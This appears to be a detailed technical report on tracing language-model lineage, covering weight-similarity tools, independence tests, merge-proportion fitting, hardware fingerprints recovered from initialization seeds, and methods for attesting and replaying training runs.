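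Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the tool's documentation, reports that Cisco set the relative importance of the five features using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one it used to measure accuracy. The tool is therefore probably less accurate on new models. It also reads the configuration files first, and if they match closely enough, it reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights. But Cisco notes that a configuration file cannot distinguish copied weights from independently trained ones, so a user who gets this verdict should check the separate score for the weights before relying on it.

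In *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), Cisco and the company VAIL later tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has trained and renamed it. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents that it built some of these models from Qwen's weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's method compared weights and used the 15 most similar of 184 models. VAIL's method compared the models' responses to fixed inputs and used the 100 most similar of 1,159.

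| Documented source of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. By weights, Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near the Qwen-based group as in the catalogue. But 20.9% of 15 neighbours is about three models, and chance alone would give about two, so the result describes the group and can't show that any single model descends from Qwen. Under the standard that Chang and colleagues follow, similar weights are never enough to establish descent. That requires official documentation that names the parent, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis.

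### How often a scan could accuse the wrong developer

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. The benchmark recorded no errors in 107 false pairs, which rules out only false-match rates above about 2.8%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in 107 independent pairs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/107, or 2.8% (a shortcut known as the rule of three).

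modelDNA's database contains 37 reference models. At 2.8%, a scan of a model that someone honestly trained from scratch would produce 37 × 0.028 false matches on average, which is about one. Roughly 65% of such scans would produce at least one.

This is the worst rate compatible with the benchmark. The true rate may be far lower, because the highest false score was well short of 0.90 and the tool sets aside candidates with a different number of layers. However, the calculation assumes that the 107 pairs are independent, and the same few models appear in them repeatedly. The pairs therefore contain less information than 107 independent pairs would, so the real upper limit is somewhat higher.

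Showing that fewer than one scan in a hundred produces a false match would take about 11,100 independent pairs (3 × 37 × 100) without an error. Developers probably haven't trained enough separate models to supply them. Cisco's 56 unrelated pairs give a weaker guarantee, an upper limit of about 5.4% on the false-match rate per pair, and its database holds roughly 150 base models.

How strongly a match suggests descent also depends on how common concealment is. Suppose developers describe 1,000 models as trained from scratch, but 20 are derivatives. A tool that finds all 20 but also falsely matches 10% of the other 980 would flag 118 models, 98 of them wrongly. A match from a broad scan is therefore a reason to run a stricter test on that pair of models.

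### Tests with exact error rates

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test for models with the same architecture. It computes a p-value, the probability of a given resemblance if the two models came from separate random starts. This doesn't require a collection of unrelated models, because the test uses the fact that hidden units have no natural order.

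Suppose a layer has three hidden units, which can be arranged in six orders. If model A is unrelated to model B, each order of A's units was equally likely, so the chance that A's actual order is the one that best matches B is 1 in 6. In models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, a layer has 11,008 units, which can be arranged in vastly more orders, so the chance is far smaller.

In the basic version of the test, Zhu and colleagues shuffle A's units 99 times and compare each shuffled copy with B. If the unshuffled A resembles B more than every copy does, the p-value is 1/100. A faster version pairs each unit in A with its closest counterpart in B and checks whether their positions match. It then combines the results from all layers.

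Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the faster version gave p-values too close to zero for the computer's usual number format to represent. The related models included Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no relationship.

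This greatly reduces the risk of false accusations. An investigator can require a p-value below one in a billion, and after comparisons with 37 reference models the chance of a false match is still at most 37 in a billion. The guarantee holds only if one of the two developers started from ordinary random weights and used a training method that treats all hidden units alike. A developer who knows their own model meets this condition can rely on the result without trusting the other developer.

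A tiny p-value shows only that the two models are related somehow. Two models that different developers fine-tuned from the same parent will also fail the test for independence. The test would not have helped settle the Rio dispute, because Rio and Nex-N2-Pro both descend from Qwen3.5.

### What disguising the weights does

A person who wants to hide a model's origin can change its weights without any training and without changing its output. The easiest way is to shuffle the hidden units and adjust the next matrix to match. Another is to multiply some weights by a number and divide the next weights by the same number.

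*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a measure that stays the same when someone shuffles or rescales a model's hidden units. In each block of a language model, one matrix, W_in, expands the data into the hidden units, and another, W_out, brings it back to the original size. The measure compares the product W_out × W_in, in which the changes to the two matrices cancel out.

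Training tends to produce similar values along this product's diagonal, so even unrelated models share a pattern there. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry. If the product is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), the average is −4 and the remainder has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). Thakur and Khoury then compute the cosine similarity between the two models' remainders for each block and average it over all blocks. In small language models, the subtraction cut the average score of independently trained pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015.

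In their experiments, descendants scored far higher than unrelated models. Among small models based on GPT-2, the fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants scored at least 0.855, and unrelated models scored at most 0.004. Among public models, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B scored above 0.99, and seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code, scored only 0.336.

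If a suspect scores higher than all seven comparison models, the p-value is 1/8 however wide the gap, which supports only a modest statistical claim. Thakur and Khoury also note that pairs built from the same few original models are not independent evidence.

The methods respond differently to the two disguises:

| Method | Shuffled hidden units | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Lost over 93% of its signal in four related pairs | Still separated related from unrelated pairs in small networks |
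| Correlation of standard deviations | No change | Distorted if the factor differs from layer to layer |
| Singular values | No change in theory | Failed in small networks |
| Exact independence test | Misses the relationship | Little change in the faster version, which compares only directions |
| Centered residual signature (Thakur and Khoury) | No change | No change |

Bin Adil and Aamir expect shuffling to defeat every signal in modelDNA except the singular values. The standard deviations would probably survive too, because they don't depend on the order of the numbers in a matrix. The singular values may be less reliable than Bin Adil and Aamir expect, since a similar measure failed in Thakur and Khoury's tests. None of the difficult cases Cisco lists for its benchmark involves deliberate disguise.

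Zhu and colleagues have a second version of their test for cases where someone may have disguised a model's origin. Many language models pass data to the hidden units through two parallel matrices, and anyone shuffling the units has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The researchers pair up the units of the two models twice, once with each matrix, and check whether the pairings agree. The result is no longer an exact p-value, although it behaved like one across 141 unrelated pairs of models. This version can compare models with different architectures, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained a layer's hidden units from scratch.

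Rotating the data that flows between blocks would destroy the signal that Thakur and Khoury measure. They argue that this would also damage most current models, because each normalization step multiplies the data by learned scales that would no longer match it after a rotation. For Llama-type models, this obstacle looks smaller than they suggest, since an attacker could first multiply those scales into the next matrix. An attacker can also train the similarity away. In a small network, Thakur and Khoury had to increase the model's error by only 1.5% to lower the score to that of an unrelated model, and by 12% to push it reliably lower.

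### Which model came first

Similarity is the same in both directions, so a high score cannot show which model is the parent. This makes a different kind of fraud possible. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who claims credit for another developer's model by presenting a close relative of it, such as a copied grandparent, as its parent. A similarity score would seem to support the claim.

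*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family, called a witness, to infer which of two models is the parent. The method measures the cosine between the directions from each model to the other and to the witness, and the model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. For example, suppose the parent is at the point (0, 0) on a map, its child is at (1, 0), and the witness, a second child, is at (0, 1). From the parent, the two children lie at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From the first child, the parent and the witness lie in partly the same direction, so the cosine is 0.71.

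Real models fit this description because developers fine-tune for different purposes, which moves the weights in nearly unrelated directions. On 176 language models from 16 families, the rule identified the right parent 95.3% of the time with one witness, and 99.4% when Li and colleagues averaged over all available witnesses. Two older methods reached 74% and 77%. The correct answers came from public model cards, so errors in the cards would affect these figures.

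The rule can fail when the child and the witness received similar training, or when the child changed much less than the witness. If the child changed a tenth as much, the rule works only when the cosine between the two models' changes is below 0.05.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when one model is a merge that includes the other. If Rio is an exact blend of Qwen3.5 and Nex-N2-Pro, it lies on the straight line between them. With Qwen as the witness, the cosine is 1 from Nex and −1 from Rio, so the rule would wrongly name Rio as the parent of Nex. Dated entries in a transparency log would be better evidence in such a case.

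A model's output can also give evidence of which model descends from which. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and later descendants inherit part of the increase. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) used this to reconstruct 25 small family trees without looking at any weights. They identified 74% of the parents correctly, where guessing would find about one in six for most of the trees. But they had the actual training examples, a full list of the tasks used to train models in the family, and every model in the tree, and an outside investigator will rarely have all three.

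### Why distillation leaves no ancestry to find

If a distilled student starts from random weights, its hidden units correspond to the teacher's no more closely than an unrelated model's do. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distilled students scored 0.002 against their teachers and unrelated models scored 0.003. The students still agreed with their teachers' predictions slightly more often than independently trained models did, so distillation had some effect on their behaviour.

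Comparing behaviour can hint at a connection between models that their weights don't show. In the Nemotron study, the models built on NVIDIA's own weights were no closer than average to Qwen in their weights, but were closer in behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain this, although Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the two catalogues.

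Some behavioural tests are fairly accurate at detecting relationships in general. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ask a suspect model multiple-choice questions to which the suspected source gives unusual wrong answers. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. At that rate, comparing an unrelated model with 37 candidates would produce about one false match in every three scans. Similar answers can also come from similar training data, so a match would not prove distillation.

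Accusations of distillation therefore need evidence other than the weights. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Comparing weights could not confirm or refute this accusation, even if the weights of every model involved were available. Relevant evidence would include the American companies' logs of who queried their models and the Chinese companies' training text.

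## Recovering merge proportions and initialization hardware from the weights

An outsider can sometimes learn more from a model's weights than whether it descends from another model. If the model is a merge, an outsider who has its parents can often calculate how much of each went into it. Some weights also keep traces of the random numbers used to initialize them, and these traces can identify the type of chip that generated the numbers.

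### Solving for the proportions of a merge

A simple merge of models A and B is a weighted average whose two shares add up to one. If A's share is p, the merged weights are p × A + (1 − p) × B, and subtracting B leaves one unknown:

merged − B = p × (A − B)

For example, two weights might be (1.1, 1.8) in model A, (1.0, 2.0) in model B and (1.06, 1.88) in the merge. A differs from B by (0.1, −0.2), and the merge differs from B by (0.06, −0.12). For both weights, the second difference is 0.6 times the first, so p = 0.6 and the merge is 60% A and 40% B.

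In real models the ratio varies a little from weight to weight, if only because of rounding. Least squares finds the p that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. This p is the sum of the products of the paired differences, divided by the sum of the squares of A − B. In the example that is (0.006 + 0.024) / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.6 again. Nex-AGI's regression in the Rio dispute was this calculation with Qwen3.5 as B.

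With more than two parents, the investigator subtracts one reference model, ideally the base that all the parents share, and fits a share for each of the others:

merged − base = p₁ × (A₁ − base) + p₂ × (A₂ − base) + …

The base gets whatever share is left over from one.

Subtracting the base matters because the parents of a merge are usually fine-tuned versions of the same model, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. The base makes up nearly all of the raw weights, and the proportions affect only small differences. In the two-weight example, an equal mixture would have been (1.05, 1.90). This differs from the actual merge by about 1% of the length of the raw weights, but by 17% of the length of what remains after subtracting B. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built the method into modelDNA, report that an ordinary regression on the raw weights, without requiring the shares to add up to one,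 produced noise. Subtracting the base leaves only the changes from each parent's fine-tuning. Changes from separate training runs point in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can separate them.

modelDNA's usual samples are enough for this. Because their positions are the same in every model, the sample from a merge is the same mixture of the samples from its parents.

Some merging methods are not plain weighted averages. Task arithmetic adds a multiple of each parent's changes to the base, which still fits the formula, although the base's share can be negative. Slerp moves from one parent to the other along an arc, but between models this similar the arc is almost a straight line. TIES and DARE break the formula for individual weights, because TIES resolves cases where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions and DARE discards a random part of each parent's changes. Bin Adil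 and Aamir expect the formula to hold on average for both, with the deviations appearing as leftover error.

### When modelDNA calls a model a merge

The fit returns proportions for any list of candidates, including candidates that have nothing to do with the model. modelDNA therefore also computes how much the mixture improves on the best single parent:

gain = 1 − (error left by the mixture) / (error left by the best single parent)

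The gain is close to 1 for an exact merge and around 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned. It is around 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tuned model that shares a base with the candidates, because adding a second parent always improves the fit slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir classify a model as a merge above a threshold of 0.30. Both 0.25 and 0.4 are close to that threshold, and heavy training after a merge could presumably push the gain below it.

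The tests of modelDNA used public models with known histories. One was NeuralPipe-7B, a slerp merge of two models based on Mistral 7B. Its published recipe changes the proportions from layer to layer. In the attention layers, one parent's share goes from 0 at one end of the network to 1 at the other, with some reversals in between. In the feed-forward layers, it goes the opposite way. modelDNA recovered both curves, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.970 between the fitted and published shares. The largest error in the attention layers was 0.048. The feed-forward fit was visibly wrong only in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and no method could separate them. The gain was 0.78, so the tool classified the model as a merge.

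Monarch-7B's author combined three parents using DARE and TIES in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but with a gain of only 0.219 it labelled the result ambiguous. DARE had added a lot of random error, and the changes in two of the parents had a correlation of 0.987, above the 0.95 at which the tool warns that it can't reliably split the shares between them. The recovered proportions were close to the true ones, but the gain was lower than an ordinary fine-tuned model typically gets, so someone without the recipe would have had no good reason to believe the proportions.

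The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a fine-tuned descendant of Monarch-7B. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and reported a single parent. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list and included its parents, the tool gave one of them a share of 0.44. It correctly did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but a careless reader could have mistaken 0.44 for a merge proportion.

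The proportions are therefore meaningful only if the investigator already suspects the right parents. modelDNA's ordinary scan flags a likely merge only if the parents come from different families, and the tool rejects merges that change the number of layers. The evidence comes from only two merges, both in the Mistral family, with published recipes and creators who weren't trying to hide anything. Still, when a merge's model card lists its parents, the method is a quick way to check the stated proportions. The NeuralPipe fit took about 200 seconds on the project's public website.

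### Traces of the first random numbers

The random numbers in an untrained network come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value called the seed. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the seed leaves biases in a model that persist through training. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, used these initial random numbers to identify hardware, in the report *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

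The method works because a graphics processor divides the job of filling the network among many parallel workers, called threads. Each thread produces its own fixed series of numbers from the seed, and the threads take turns filling positions. Here is a simplified example in which A1 is thread A's first number and A2 its second:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with 3 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
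| Chip with 4 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 |

The same seed gives the same series on both chips, but the numbers land in different places from the fourth position on. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the real thread counts. The software, PyTorch, uses 2,048 threads per processing unit when the job is large enough. Nvidia's older Hopper chips (the H100 SXM, H200 and H800) have 132 units and so use 270,336 threads. In the newer Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300 have 148 units and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

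Training overwrites most of the initial weights, but some survive almost unchanged, such as those in the rows reserved for tokens that never appeared in the training text. Elsewhere, according to Owen, the weights keep only a weak statistical relationship to their initial values. The researchers searched for the combination of seed and thread count that best reproduced the surviving traces. They then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights they had left out of the search.

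### Matches for six Chinese models

The search found Blackwell layouts in six models from four Chinese laboratories. Earlier models from all four matched Hopper:

| Laboratory | Latest listed model to match Hopper | Models that match Blackwell (processing units) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (148), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (152) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 (152), Kimi K3.1-Pro (152) |
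| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M3 (148) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | Ling-3.1-flash (152) |

The six findings are probably not all independent. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be a later checkpoint of the same model.

A search this large will turn up some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations and expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations (sigma) above the average. This is reasonable, since a common approximation for the largest of N independent random results, √(2 ln N), gives 7.7. Each of the six models has a match of at least 49 sigma, and the highest is 1,385 sigma, which rules out luck. The analysis could still be wrong about what else could produce the same pattern, and other checks have to address that.

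In one check of 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method's results matched the disclosures every time. By the rule of three, 24 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The method is also less specific than the disclosures because it can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 SXM or an H200.

The researchers also generated starting numbers on physical chips. SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026) reports that a B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, 445 of them bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

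The only other explanation Unemployment Labs identified is AMD's MI300X chip, which users can configure to run with 148 or 152 of its units. The researchers confirmed that it then produces the same layout. But AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results for one of the calculations involved. Owen reports that of 377 values where the two differ, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched Nvidia's on 363 and AMD's on none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, including Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a laboratory would have had to configure a whole cluster this unusual way. The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so an AMD explanation would still leave a question about export controls.

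### Limits of the hardware finding

The initial weights identify the chips that generated them, which may not be the chips used for training, since a laboratory could create the weights on one system and move them to another. A model can also involve two generations of hardware. Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period, with a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

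It is still a reasonable guess that a laboratory trained its model on the kind of chip it used for initialization, and the report presents the finding as support for that inference, not proof. Publicity for the finding made stronger claims. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces a post in which DePue claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the laboratories had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* (2026) also refers to training.

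A match with Blackwell can't establish that anyone broke the law, because the weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the laboratories got access. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu explains that US export controls govern where a chip is shipped, not who uses it.

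In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Kimi K3's 152-unit layout fits the GB300 and the GB200 equally well. Checking whether Moonshot acquired the servers or used GB300s in Thailand would require evidence from outside the weights, such as purchase records, rental contracts and data-centre logs.

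Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment in July, and none of the four laboratories appears to have answered the November report. Unemployment Labs has published its code and samples of the weights, so other researchers can repeat part of the work. SecurityLab noted on 16 November that nobody had independently confirmed all the conclusions. Replication by a separate group would strengthen the findings more than another very high sigma value from Unemployment Labs.

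### Undisclosed facts that outsiders can check

Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the model cards, GitHub pages and papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the hub in May 2026. As the title indicates, many publishers don't disclose what hardware they used. Unemployment Labs supplied some of this missing information without the developers' help, just as a merge fit can supply proportions that a model card omits.

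Recovery works only for facts that left a numerical trace in the released files. A merge script changes every weight according to its proportions, and a chip's thread count determines where the initial values go. The country where a cluster stood and the name of the person who approved the run leave no such trace. Even a fact that usually leaves a trace may not do so in a particular model. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in the weights. That is consistent with Meituan's statement but doesn't confirm it, since training may have erased such a pattern.

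Developers who know about the method can also interfere with it. Overwriting the rows for unused tokens would remove the clearest traces without affecting ordinary use, but weaker traces in other weights would remain. A developer could probably also plant a false trace by writing software that fills the network in the order another chip would use. The method is therefore more convincing for models released before November 2026 than for later ones.

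An honest developer could make the check much easier by publishing the seed, initialization code, PyTorch version and chip type alongside the model. An outsider with the same chip would then have to test one combination instead of trillions. A match would tie the released weights to the declared start of a training run. Everything between that start and the final checkpoint would need separate records.

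## Recording and proving the training run

A network's initial random numbers can leave traces in the finished weights, but the learning rate, the order of the training text and most of the intermediate training steps usually can't be recovered from the weights. Anyone who wants evidence about these needs a record that the developer made during training.

### A signed build statement

The simplest such record is an attestation in the in-toto format that model signing already uses. Its predicate, which today's model signatures leave nearly empty, would state how the released files came about:

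- the exact version of the training code;
- the configuration, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the random seed;
- the hash of the parent checkpoint, if there was one;
- hashes of the training data;
- the software versions and the type of chip.

SLSA's general-purpose fields can hold all of this, and a training platform can fill them in automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes one tool that does so, AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, while the model trains. Automation prevents accidental omissions. If IplanRio's merge script had written such a statement, it would have listed Nex-N2-Pro, because a merge script has to load both parent models. But whoever controls the platform can change what it writes, so the statement is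 still only the developer's claim.

A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, extends the idea to later conversions. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the draft records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, plus an error tolerance for each layer. It is an individual draft, not an IETF standard. The tool's hash identifies a program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on a different kind of machine.

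### Committing to the data before training

A training set may contain millions of documents, and a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes behind Sigstore's log, condenses all their hashes into one. For four files, A, B, C and D, it looks like this:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Files | a = hash(A), b = hash(B), c = hash(C), d = hash(D) |
| Pairs | ab = hash(a, b), cd = hash(c, d) |
| Root | hash(ab, cd) |

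The developer publishes only the root. Changing one letter of C would change c, cd and the root. To prove later that B was in the set, the developer shows B, a and cd. A verifier computes b from B, then ab, then the root, and checks that it matches the published root.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) hashes each example together with its source, its licence and a hash of the preprocessing code, so none of these can be altered later without changing the hash. An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a file is present but not that one is absent. Proving absence takes something like the tree with secret positions that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed.

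A developer who builds the tree after release can leave out a novel whose author has already complained, and nobody could tell from the root. Publishing the root before training prevents this. Akgül and colleagues have the trainer publish the data root, the hash of the starting weights, and the hash of a manifest with the settings in advance. These values don't show that the trainer then used the committed data, or that the data match the model card's description.

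Developers often object that they don't know the final settings until they have tried several. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for scientists who check one another's models, lets them experiment freely first. Before starting the run that counts, they post a complete plan for it to a shared ledger. The ledger also keeps rejected attempts, so scientists cannot quietly discard them.

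### Rerunning parts of the training

A verifier with access to the data can test the record by repeating part of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called proof of learning, in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and logs the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains to the next and compares the result with the saved one. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) save the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data along with the weights, because a rerun that lacks any of these can take a different path.

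Proof of learning accepted results that were close enough, since reruns on ordinary hardware rarely match exactly, but this tolerance proved to be a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues cite two studies in which attackers could construct passing logs for less than the cost of honest training. Xia and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues' *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (2023) for the danger that a forger stays within the tolerance at every check while the small deviations add up. Choi and colleagues' proof of training data, a related scheme that checks which data a trainer used, has a similar limitation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that both schemes give only probabilistic evidence, and that a few training examples may be enough to plant a backdoor.

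Later systems remove the tolerance. Xia and colleagues make the graphics processors' arithmetic repeatable and require the rerun to match bit for bit. They tested this on LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. All 2,100 steps they repeated, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, matched exactly. Repeatable arithmetic and record-keeping made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on long texts. The verifier needs the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer.

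They also planted three false entries in the record of a 100-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model. A random audit of ten steps caught one at step 35, where the recorded size of the weight update was zero but the rerun produced about 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training itself took 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two entries caught both.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did the same for a full pretraining run. Their model, OPEN-1B, has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for 27.8 days. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Gensyn's arithmetic library adds numbers in the same order on every machine, so an auditor can repeat a step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get identical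 bits. The library is proprietary, and an audit fully independent of Gensyn would need a second implementation of it. As of late 2026, OPEN-1B appears to be the largest pretraining run that outsiders can replay exactly.

On the same 48 chips, standard software ran 5.2 times as fast as the software Gensyn used, or about 6.7 times as fast when the time spent hashing every step is included. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B scores 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo.

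The trainer must also store the checkpoints. Each OPEN-1B checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, at 10 bytes per parameter for weights and optimizer averages, and the whole series takes about 13 terabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints takes less space but lengthens each check, and *OVIG* (2026) makes this trade-off configurable for each deployment. To save space in SciCheck, the trainer commits to each epoch's checkpoints (an epoch is one pass through the data), learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints for the rest.

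Checking training logs is less reliable than rerunning the training. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs by copying statistics from genuine ones, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell them from honest runs. Rerunning segments did catch the fabricated runs, though only on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is forged and a verifier reruns k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one forgery is

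1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the run is forged, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one forged part. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/f checks, where f is the forged fraction, however long the run is.

The formula holds only if the trainer can't predict the draw. Otherwise, the trainer could do honest work only in the places that will be checked. The trainer therefore has to commit to all the checkpoints before the draw. Xia and colleagues' design then takes its random numbers from a public service that publishes new ones at fixed intervals, although their prototype generated them locally. SciCheck can use the next entry in a blockchain instead.

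A forger who needs to alter only one segment is much harder to catch. The later segments pass because they are computed correctly from the altered weights. If one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps were false, 300 random checks would have a 0.4% chance (300/80,957) of finding it. As with a single altered block in a quantized file, a 95% chance of detection would require checking 95% of the steps. Longer segments don't help, because each check then takes proportionally more work.

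Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check the whole run between them, which would catch even a single false step. The volunteers would have to coordinate, because if they made 80,957 checks but chose each step at random, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked. Checking every step would take more than 1,300 chip-days (48 chips for 27.8 days). The published hashes make a complete audit possible, but people still have to do that work to complete it.

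Xia and colleagues tried targeting checks at steps where the model's reported error or the size of its updates changed suddenly. They altered five steps in each of several 200-step runs and calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step. When the alteration was a quadrupled learning rate, targeting cut the number from 74 with random checks to 19. When the alteration was a skipped update, targeting raised the number to 92 in two runs out of three. Calculating these figures required knowing which steps were altered, and a real auditor would not know this. The trainer also reports the error and update sizes and could smooth them, so purely random checks are the safer default.

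### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can attest to a training run, as it can to a quantization, without anyone repeating the work. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and encrypts the machine's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter that memory. The processor then signs the hash with a key whose certificate traces back to the manufacturer. On recent systems, the graphics processor also supplies a signed report. A verifier who knows the hash of the expected training program can conclude that genuine hardware loaded this program. To record the training itself, the program must also hash the data it reads and the weights it writes, and the hardware must sign those hashes.

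Erfan and colleagues describe three research systems of this kind. AICert ties the training configuration, the dataset hashes and the resulting model to a hardware-signed proof. Laminator produces signed "property cards" with verifiable statements about a model. Atlas combines trusted hardware with a transparency log to record a model's whole life cycle. A system that signs dataset hashes, like AICert, addresses the question of which data a trainer used. Akgül and colleagues argue that trusted hardware alone can't settle this question, which is true when the hardware's report covers only the loaded software.

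*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written by employees of the company Confidential.ai, has the best recent figures on how much confidential computing slows training. On one server with eight B200 chips, the protection slowed the training of a 41-billion-parameter model by 13% and of a roughly 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, by 11%. Nearly all of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the chips. Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers increased the slowdown to 24%.

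These models are far larger than any that anyone has replayed exactly, but Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. They did not publish an attested model, test whether the protection holds against an attacker, or connect several servers. Large training runs need fast links between servers, and the protected mode blocks the usual method, in which the network card reads the graphics processor's memory directly. The data must pass through the main processors instead, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training.

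The signed evidence doesn't cover every component, even within one server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Nvidia's newer B300 systems, where several customers can share the switches that connect the chips. A customer can verify the processor and the graphics chips, but not the software that manages the switches or the routes it has set. A verifier also has to trust Intel and Nvidia to have designed the chips soundly and kept their signing keys safe.

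### Zero-knowledge proofs

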